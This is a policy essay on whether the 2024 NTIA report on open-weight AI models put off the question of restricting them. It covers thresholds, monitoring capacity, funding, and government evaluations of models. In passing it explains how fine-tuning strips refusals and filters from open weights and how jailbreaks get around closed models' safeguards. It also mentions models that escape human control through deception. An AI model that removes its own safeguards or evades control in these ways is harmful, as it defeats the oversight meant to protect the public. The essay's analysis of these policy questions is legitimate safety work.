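# The criticism that the 2024 NTIA report on open-weight AI models "kicked the can down the road"

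## What did the NTIA report recommend, and who said it kicked the can down the road?

On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report to President Biden on powerful AI models that anyone can download and run. The report mainly addressed whether the federal government should restrict the release of such models. NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The criticism is that NTIA "kicked the can down the road" by putting off its answer to a hard question the President had asked.

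### What publishing model weights changes

An AI model's weights are a very long series of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through a website or programming interface. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, inspect, modify and run it. A July industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), uses the same definition.

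Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new data. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. A clinic can use it to make a health chatbot, and others can use it to remove safeguards. If a developer has trained its model to refuse requests for malware and added filters, someone with the weights can train away the refusals, remove the filters and share the altered copy. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, often with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks), but the company running a closed model can screen what people send to it. NTIA judged that such defenses do not reliably work on open-weight models.

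The developer also can no longer monitor its users or take the model back. A hosting site can delete the file, but people who already have a copy can share it by other routes. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. This irreversibility matters a great deal to the criticism of NTIA, because waiting could be far more damaging when a later decision can't undo the harm.

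Open weights also have benefits. People who run a model on their own machines don't have to send their data to the developer, which matters in healthcare and finance. Academics and small companies can work with models they could never afford to train, and a few large developers lose some of their hold on the market. The trade-off looked much the same two years later. Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user, but also as the end of any gatekeeping against criminals.

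### Marginal risk

Much of NTIA's reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and other existing technologies already pose. NTIA counted a risk only if it was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models and ordinary technology such as search engines. For a policy restricting weights, future releases also had to add risk beyond that of the open-weight models already in circulation, since no policy could recall those.

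A new open-weight model adds marginal risk if it gives people dangerous help they could not easily get elsewhere. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium adds no marginal risk if a search engine turns up the same explanation. If a closed model will give the explanation after a simple jailbreak, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds little. In July 2024, NTIA thought that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than a person could already find on the internet, but that future models might.

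The concept is sensibly meant to stop the government from treating open-weight models more harshly than other things that are just as dangerous, and commenters generally accepted it. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. But the concept is difficult to apply in time because, as NTIA itself acknowledged, researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and their results provide little evidence about the next one. NTIA warned that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released."

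If the first evidence comes from a closed model, the government still has some time before open-weight developers catch up, but if it comes from an open-weight model, it is too late to restrict that model.

### What the President asked for

Biden commissioned the report in October 2023, in section 4.6 of an executive order on AI. He directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, to consult the public and then report to him on the benefits and risks of publishing model weights. He also required the report to include "policy and regulatory recommendations."

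Section 4.6 concerned "dual-use foundation models," the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, that find and exploit software flaws automatically, or that escape human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (here, weights). NTIA set the threshold at 10 billion and acknowledged that this left out many highly capable open-weight models.

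The consultation opened in February 2024 and gave people 30 days to reply. In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked, among other things, about the government's role in "guiding, supporting, or restricting" the availability of weights, so restriction was an option from the start. NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. A week before NTIA published its report, Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest open-weight model. CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote that the model reportedly performed about as well as the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 on a variety of tests.

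NTIA was advising the President and had no power to restrict anything itself. Axios (2024) reported that the Biden administration was "instructing the government" not to restrict large open models, which makes a recommendation to the President sound like an order from him. Any restriction would have needed an agency with powers under existing law, or a new law from Congress. NTIA mentioned the Export Administration Act as one possible basis but did not examine the legal question in detail. A fair criticism therefore has to be about the quality of NTIA's advice rather than its failure to ban anything. Biden asked for regulatory recommendations and got, for the most part, a plan for gathering and weighing more information.

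### The three options and the choice

One option was to restrict the weights of some or all dual-use foundation models. NTIA listed several possible restrictions, including a ban on publication, export controls, licenses, government review before release, and a staged release in which access widens as the developer checks for problems. Restrictions might keep dangerous models away from malicious users and rival states. They would also make advanced models less transparent, slow down safety research and push investment abroad, and they would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, much as some courts have found that it protects open-source software.

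At the other extreme, the government could accept open release, or promote it through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers the least, but NTIA objected that it would leave the government less able to understand or address the risks.

NTIA chose the middle course of continuing to evaluate the models and building the capacity to respond. It argued that monitoring would give the government time to hire people and learn, and would allow measures aimed at particular risks. It acknowledged that monitoring would need significant investment across many parts of government and would burden companies, especially small ones. If done badly, monitoring could use up public money "without substantially mitigating risks."

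NTIA made this choice because it concluded that the evidence on marginal risk did not justify imposing restrictions in 2024 or ruling them out permanently. It added that a ban would cut off further evidence, because outsiders learn about these models by working with them. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) put the recommendation more narrowly, as advice not to restrict weights for "currently available systems." On that wording, the agency had reached a decision about the models of 2024 but not about the next generation.

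The plan has three steps. First, the government collects evidence. It encourages audits of leading models, including closed ones, and requires them where it has the authority. It also conducts and funds research, and keeps a list of specific risks, each with indicators (measurable signs of whether the risk is growing) and thresholds (the levels at which it should reconsider its policy). Second, it evaluates the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds. It also tracks what NTIA called the "policymaking runway," the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. Third, if the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits, it restricts access to certain models or takes other measures, such as controlling the materials for a weapon. NTIA attached a sample table matching levels of one risk to possible responses, and it conceded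 that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

### Looking for the critics

Searches for "kicked the can down the road" and similar phrases, such as "punt" and "wait and see," turned up no critic who used them about the report. Someone may well have used the phrase in a newsletter or a talk, but without a known source, it is best treated as a summary of objections.

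The closest trace of this criticism is in a defense of the report. Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote in September in *NTIA’s Balanced Approach* that the agency's approach was "more than 'wait and see.'" Venzke read the report as a call for early investment in the people and infrastructure that monitoring requires. Venzke seems to be answering or anticipating critics who would call the report wait-and-see, but the article names none.

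Most people who commented early on the report thought it had taken a side, and those who saw it as an endorsement of openness had no particular reason to complain of delay. Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, spoke to the Associated Press of "a more balanced view" than the strong narrative about risk of a year before. *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (O'Brien, 2024), which carried the interview, ran under a headline ending "for now at least" and quoted no critic. CSET said NTIA had come out in favor of open models, and contrasted the report with SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for some of the ways people used them. The Open Technology Institute welcomed the report's broad approach in New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy*.

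Two smaller reactions come closer to this criticism. On the day of publication, Eugene van der Watt warned in DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses ‘open’ AI models* (2024) that if the risks caught regulators unaware, nobody could put the AI genie back in its bottle. A reader commenting in the newsletter From the New World called the recommendation "pretty sensible," but wanted to make sure that the option to restrict weights later would remain. Both worried about whether the government could still act later if it held off in 2024, but neither accused NTIA of dodging the question.

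Requests submitted before the report give a better idea of where a safety-minded critic would find it lacking. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group concerned with AI safety, contributed its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) to the consultation on 29 March, four months before the report came out. The Center made two main recommendations. It wanted better monitoring and forecasting methods to predict when developers might build highly capable AI. It also wanted the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

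NTIA accepted the request for monitoring and forecasting. Its recommendations included "leading indicators," such as the abilities of the best closed models, which suggest what open-weight models will be able to do months or years later. It did not accept the request to keep high-risk weights from wide release. The Center for AI Policy wanted the government to prevent such releases, while NTIA wanted the government to be able to consider preventing them after gathering evidence. Anyone who had made both requests could fairly say that NTIA accepted the easier one and postponed the harder one, but that doesn't show that the Center ever said so.

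### Three separate charges

The can-kicking complaint runs together three charges that need different evidence.

1. NTIA set no thresholds or triggers. It told the government to watch for rising risk without fixing the level at which policy should change, or a rule that a stated action must follow once a risk reaches that level.
2. The government had no means to monitor. Watching the models takes staff, money and access to systems that companies have not yet released, and the charge is that NTIA rested its whole plan on a capacity nobody had funded.
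3. NTIA was wrong to postpone the decision. On this view the time to restrict weights, at least for the most dangerous models, was before their release, and waiting for proof of harm meant waiting too long.

A reader can accept one of these charges and reject the others. Even if NTIA was right to wait, it may have failed to specify what the government was waiting for. Precise thresholds would have been of little use if the government had nobody to take the measurements. The charge about thresholds matters most to people who think NTIA was right to wait, because anyone who wanted restrictions in July 2024 thought it was already time for them.

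## Did the report set thresholds for restricting open-weight models?

NTIA recommended that the government have thresholds but left it to choose them later. The report does not specify a level of risk at which the agency would advise restricting a model's weights. The closest it comes is a sample table in an appendix.

### The scheme

Under NTIA's plan, each risk on the government's list would have indicators, thresholds and a set of possible policy responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as how well AI agents can act on the world outside the computer. Others would be social, such as how many people use a system, or how easily someone could buy physical materials that become more dangerous when combined with AI.

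NTIA also listed what whoever set the thresholds should weigh: present and predicted capabilities, the law, the benefits of open models, the difficulty of enforcing restrictions abroad, and whether some other measure would reduce the risk better than withholding weights. Two officials could weigh all of these carefully and still set very different thresholds. NTIA said the government should also establish criteria for which models to test before developers publish the weights, but it didn't propose any.

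### The sample table

The appendix, "Monitoring Template," covers one risk, that AI models increase the number of people who could make a weapon. It has two indicators with four levels each. One is how much specialized education a person would still need to succeed with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from heavily regulated suppliers (with licenses for buyers and sellers, for example) down to a local store. Evaluators would test leading open and closed models, and experts would judge how much the models helped and whether they made it possible to use materials that are easier to get.

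The table below gives the responses NTIA listed for each combination. "Models" means restricting certain classes of models, both open weights and access to closed models. "Materials" means restricting particular materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models through the developer's service.

| Source of materials | Average person could succeed | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
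|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | do nothing |
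| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | models | models | do nothing | do nothing |

In NTIA's example, a person with a specialized master's degree could make a weapon with a model's help, using legally unrestricted materials from a specialty supplier. The government should then consider restricting either certain models or certain materials. If a better model would let a hobbyist succeed with the same materials, the government should also consider controls on fine-tuning. If success instead required a doctorate, the only option to consider would be restricting materials.

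The other indicator, regulation of the materials, can be changed in the same way. For the person with the master's degree, light regulation, such as purchase tracking, doesn't change the options, but heavy regulation changes the response to "do nothing."

The table has a fairly definite threshold for restricting models. It never lists restriction as a response if the user needs a doctorate. It lists restriction at the master's level unless the materials are heavily regulated, and always at the bachelor's level or below. Restriction appears in 11 of the 16 combinations and is the only response in two. NTIA's staff were evidently able to write down a plausible threshold based on what a model enables people to do.

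Even so, an official could not use the table alone to decide what to do about open weights in particular. The listed restriction covers both open and closed models, and neither indicator measures marginal risk, which the official would have to assess separately. NTIA also didn't specify what evidence would show that someone with a master's degree could succeed, or how reliably they would have to succeed.

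### Thresholds without triggers

NTIA offered the template to illustrate how decisions might work, "rather than suggest specific mitigation strategies and thresholds." It left real cases to subject-matter experts and advised deferring to agencies that already monitored AI risks in their own fields.

Even if an agency had adopted the table unchanged, it would not have had to act. When an indicator meets its threshold, the government "should consider intervening." The responsible agency then looks at the listed options, which it "may or may not decide to recommend." Any restriction would also have to pass NTIA's test of marginal risks against benefits. In its fact sheet, NTIA described the thresholds as a way to "signal a potential change in policy," whereas a trigger would require a stated action.

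That action could be a required decision rather than an automatic ban. For example, NTIA could have recommended that once a closed model tested at the master's level in the table, the Commerce Department would have 90 days to advise the President on whether to restrict open-weight models of similar ability, and to publish its reasons. Officials would have kept their discretion but could not have postponed the decision indefinitely.

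The recommendations also name no lead agency and set no deadline. They are mostly addressed to "the federal government," and the appendix refers to the agency responsible for a risk without naming it. NTIA noted that the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, planned to examine leading models before and after deployment, but it did not give the institute the job of setting thresholds. This gap is harder to defend than the missing numbers. NTIA specializes in telecommunications, so it had good reason to leave thresholds for weapons to other experts, but it could have proposed which experts should set them and a deadline for doing so.

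### The argument from Llama

NTIA avoided a fixed number mainly because such numbers go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, too few to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Yet it outperforms Meta's older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, even though the older model has 70 billion parameters and does meet the definition. A rule restricting models above 10 billion parameters would have applied only to the weaker model. Specialized models can be even smaller. Evo, which works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about 7 billion parameters, and some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions.

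NTIA expected limits on computing power to become outdated too as algorithms and chips improved. It added in an endnote that this could justify either a wider or a narrower rule. A wider rule would be needed to cover small models if they became dangerous, but it would be unenforceable if very many people could train them.

These are good arguments against limits on model size, but they are much weaker against capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. If a model enables someone with a master's degree to make a weapon, it doesn't matter whether the model has 8 billion parameters or 800 billion. The Llama comparison is, if anything, a reason to prefer capability thresholds, and NTIA came close to this view. It included "evaluated capabilities" in a list of ten factors for deciding which models to monitor and act on. In another endnote, it suggested that a restriction based on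 a demonstrated capability, such as evading human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression.

Capability thresholds also have problems. A test before release may understate what a model can do after outsiders fine-tune it or connect it to better tools. Benchmarks are incomplete, and NTIA warned that restrictions based on specific ones might not address some key risks. The most direct test of the appendix's first indicator would be to have people try to make the weapon, which nobody could responsibly arrange, so evaluators would have to rely on substitutes and argue about what the results meant. But these difficulties seem a better argument for a provisional threshold with a review date than for no threshold.

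### Rules that did fix a number

Several governments and agencies did set numerical thresholds around this time. They based them on the computing power used to train a model, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations.

The executive order that commissioned NTIA's report also set a reporting threshold for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies that crossed this threshold only had to report to the government. In a law firm briefing, *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, Meyer and Tsang pointed out that no publicly known model had exceeded half that amount by April 2024. They also attributed the number to NTIA, which never adopted it as a threshold for restriction. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of the new administration in January 2025, according to a legal article on Mondaq.

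California's SB 1047 used the same number but attached heavier duties to it. Developers would have had to guard their models against "unsafe post-training modifications" and be able to shut them down completely. It is hard to see how a developer could promise to prevent unsafe modifications when anyone can fine-tune the weights. The shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control, and Meyer and Tsang thought it unclear where that control ended after a public release. The bill did not prohibit open release, but it might well have discouraged it for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, which is similar to NTIA's argument about Llama.

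The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, which the leading models had already reached when the Act took effect in August 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Even then, they may publish the weights if they meet their other obligations. These duties have applied since August 2025. Although the threshold is set in law, the European Commission can revise it as technology changes.

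In January 2025, less than six months after NTIA's report, another Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set a training-compute threshold for export controls on model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered advanced chips, introduced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. Open-weight models were exempt because US export regulations do not cover published technology.

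The threshold would also rise as developers published larger models. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule did not cover any model that took less computing power to train than the most advanced published one. This would have kept the threshold from becoming outdated, but for anyone worried about open weights it would have been counterproductive, because a more powerful open release would have loosened the controls on closed models while staying exempt itself. The one limit on the exemption was that the rule could cover a model made by further training an open-weight model, if that training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open-weight model had needed, whichever was higher.

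Commerce announced in May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. The rule was therefore still legally in effect in May 2026, though nobody was enforcing it.

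None of these measures set a threshold above which a developer may not publish a model's weights. This somewhat weakens the criticism of NTIA for not setting one. But the other authorities were mainly dealing with different problems, and Biden had asked NTIA specifically about open weights.

### Proposals for open-weight thresholds

A suitable form for such a rule already existed in 2024. That September, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, published a primer on "if-then commitments." Under these, a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and will delay release if it needs time to add them. NTIA's scheme contains no such obligation to act. AI developers had started to write safety policies along these lines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that every such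 policy METR studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds. NTIA knew of this work, since it cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as a possible basis for industry norms.

Protections for open-weight models have to be in place before release. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed releasing models in stages. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, access would begin through a monitored service and widen toward full publication only when the evidence supports it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release, along with stronger safeguards and a more resilient society. NTIA had also called for thresholds but left others to set them.

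MacCarthy (2026) made a firmer proposal in August 2026, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to review open models as it reviews closed ones and to ban those that fail. The government would enforce the ban through US hosting sites and cloud companies. A failed review would trigger the ban, but MacCarthy doesn't define failure, so the proposal sets no threshold.

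One objection is that a model may pass the review with its safeguards in place, but criminals may use a version with them removed. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. Testing the open model with its safeguards already removed, and applying the threshold to that version, would answer the objection better.

Developers seldom provide the evidence that a threshold would need. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation methods that account for the particular risks of open weights. They also reviewed 37 open-weight model families released from January 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria, and most met none.

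The federal government's most recent framework does not set thresholds for open-weight models either. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for testing models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the system covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes open models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told AI companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models.

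## Did the government have the means to monitor and to act?

NTIA conceded a good part of this charge by acknowledging that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and would have to invest heavily to build it. NTIA's *Recommendations* describe building that capacity as a significant part of the advice. The case for waiting depended on the government using the time to do so.

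### What the plan required

The government would need technical specialists, social scientists, policy analysts, and lawyers who knew privacy, copyright and First Amendment law. It would also need access to, and audits of, the leading closed models. NTIA wanted the government to require audits "where authority exists," but didn't identify anyone who had that authority. Agencies would have to work closely together because the risks ranged from biological weapons to privacy.

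Some of the means to monitor and act already existed. Biden's 2023 executive order had started a hiring drive for AI specialists and provided for the government to collect safety test results from certain developers. The US AI Safety Institute planned to test leading models, and the Department of Energy planned to study models on its supercomputers.

NTIA didn't estimate what the plan would cost. It named two research programs that could support outside researchers, but otherwise didn't say where the money should come from. Only Congress can appropriate funds, but the report was addressed to the President, who sends Congress a budget request every year. NTIA could have given him an estimate to include in the next one.

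### The money Congress provided

The AI Safety Institute was best placed to do the monitoring. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like NTIA, is a Commerce Department agency. In 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

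The $10 million for CAISI in 2026 was a maximum. The spending agreement, whose wording appears in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole and "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI.

The claim that nobody had funded monitoring is therefore slightly exaggerated. The institute had money when NTIA wrote its report, but that money had to cover all of its work on AI, and the wider system NTIA described had no budget of its own. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 of them and leaves nothing for computing. No official head count has been found. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI could use more resources and that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private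 sector.

Funding requests varied much more than the amounts Congress granted. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration requested a $325 million cut to NIST as a whole for fiscal 2026 and that a House panel rejected it. Congress eventually gave NIST $1.85 billion. In April 2026, a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), asked for more funding in fiscal 2027 without naming a figure.

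A House bill to establish CAISI in law, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Obernolte still told Kratsios that CAISI probably needed close to $100 million, ten times what it was getting. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but committee approval doesn't give CAISI any money.

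### The power to restrict

Even a well-funded monitoring body would have needed someone with the legal power to act on its findings. NTIA mentioned the Export Administration Act and new legislation as possible sources of that power but examined neither in detail. It also raised the possibility of requiring hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites.

Export controls are an awkward way to restrict open-weight models. The regulations do not cover published technology, as the January 2025 export rule recognized, so they could apply to weights only before a developer publishes them. It is unclear whether Commerce could use them to stop an American developer from publishing. They offer even less control over a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights from China.

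In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two closed AI models. It told Anthropic that the company needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The government can evidently act quickly when a company controls access to a model. Anthropic could not have disabled the models worldwide if their weights had been published.

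The First Amendment is another obstacle. If publishing weights counts as speech, as some commenters told NTIA, the government would need a strong justification for restricting it. A rule requiring a license before publication would be especially vulnerable, because American courts are most suspicious of orders that prevent speech in advance. The government could argue that it was regulating what a model does, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, rather than any idea the weights express. NTIA thought this argument was legally safer, but said courts would have to decide which restrictions affected expression.

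NTIA could reasonably leave it to lawyers to decide which restrictions existing law allowed, but it should have asked them to start. It could have recommended that the Justice and Commerce Departments answer that question and draft a bill for the restrictions that needed new law. Courts can take years to settle such questions, and by NTIA's own reasoning the government would have only the "policymaking runway" before open-weight models caught up with closed ones.

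### Federal policy after January 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, he removed the basis for the hiring drive and for the collection of test results, both of which NTIA had cited as progress. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name with a different emphasis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June 2025, promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. A week earlier, he had described a place where companies could have their models checked, and added, "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

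The center changed its name again after Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assessing American and foreign models, and opposing other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The list does not include setting thresholds for open-weight models.

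The administration has generally supported open weights since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but it has said little about them recently. In August 2026 the White House published a 24-page national security technology strategy that lists AI among 15 critical areas but never mentions open weights (Stan 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), comes closest to the thresholds NTIA wanted. Trump directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. However, the threshold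 concerns only cyber capabilities, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The order also relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two years after NTIA's report, a President again asked for more monitoring without new funding.

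The resulting framework excludes open-weight models and, as Axios reported, expressly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and in October 2026 *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models it covered. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the exemption seemed to leave out the models that most worried Washington, Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

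Supporters of the exemption think the checks for closed models are a poor fit for open ones. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) argued that treating the two alike would create paperwork without giving equal protection. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. They were responding to officials' suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. MacCarthy opposes the exemption but agrees with the campaigners that a ban on all open models would be a terrible idea.

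As of early December 2026, no federal law, order or agency rule appears to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. No agency seems to have published the list of risks, indicators and thresholds that NTIA recommended.

### CAISI's evaluations of open-weight models

The government has nevertheless done some of the monitoring. CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, beginning with DeepSeek's in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

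When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model on cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick them to suit the results. Two of the nine used non-public tasks, which developers were less likely to have trained their models on.

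CAISI then combined the scores with a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converted the estimated abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

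By this measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months, which would have left the government much less time to act. Much of the difference between the two estimates came from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On CAISI's private software engineering test, they got 44% and 78%.

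CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also looked at safeguards. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June, three weeks before the assessment is dated. It refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI warned that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, but did not test a version with the safeguards removed.

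The British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two bodies published their joint findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

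The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

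The findings came out four days before the planned release of the weights, which is close to the early warning NTIA had in mind. But the government had no published threshold to compare the findings with and no obvious way to stop a company in Beijing from releasing the weights. The assessment contains no recommendation about the release.

The evaluations are also better at measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones than at measuring the danger to the public. To place a model in NTIA's sample table, an official would have to know how much education a person would still need to make a weapon with the model's help. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so an official could not use it to place GLM-5.2 in the table.

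### What NTIA could have foreseen

Congress gave the institute $10 million a year under both Biden and Trump, so the change of administration did not cause the shortage of money. NTIA had already acknowledged under Biden that the government lacked capacity.

NTIA could also have foreseen the end of Biden's executive order. A President can revoke a predecessor's order at will, and NTIA published its report about three months before an election. The Republican platform, adopted the month the report came out, promised to repeal the order. NTIA could have urged Congress to put the institute and the reporting of test results into law, which would have made both harder to undo.

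It would be unfair to blame NTIA for how the Trump administration used the government's capacity to monitor and act. NTIA had advised the government to decide which models needed testing before developers published their weights. The Trump administration set up a program for testing models before release but exempted open-weight models.

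## Was it reasonable to wait for more evidence?

The charge that NTIA was wrong to postpone its decision rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
2. Proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its release.
3. Closed models usually gain a capability before open-weight models do, which gives the government some warning.
4. The government should therefore settle its rule for acting before the warning comes.

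NTIA accepted all the premises of this argument but not its conclusion. It even wrote that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model, but it put off making a rule.

The conclusion doesn't imply that the government should have restricted anything in July 2024, because a rule could allow every release until a model shows some specified capability. The argument also requires that the warning be too short for officials to work out a rule after it arrives, and that an American rule affect which weights become public.

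### The policymaking runway

Whether the warning is too short depends on what NTIA called the policymaking runway, the lag between closed and open-weight models. A restriction can keep a capability out of open-weight models only if

time to detect the capability + time to decide and enforce < lag between closed and open-weight models.

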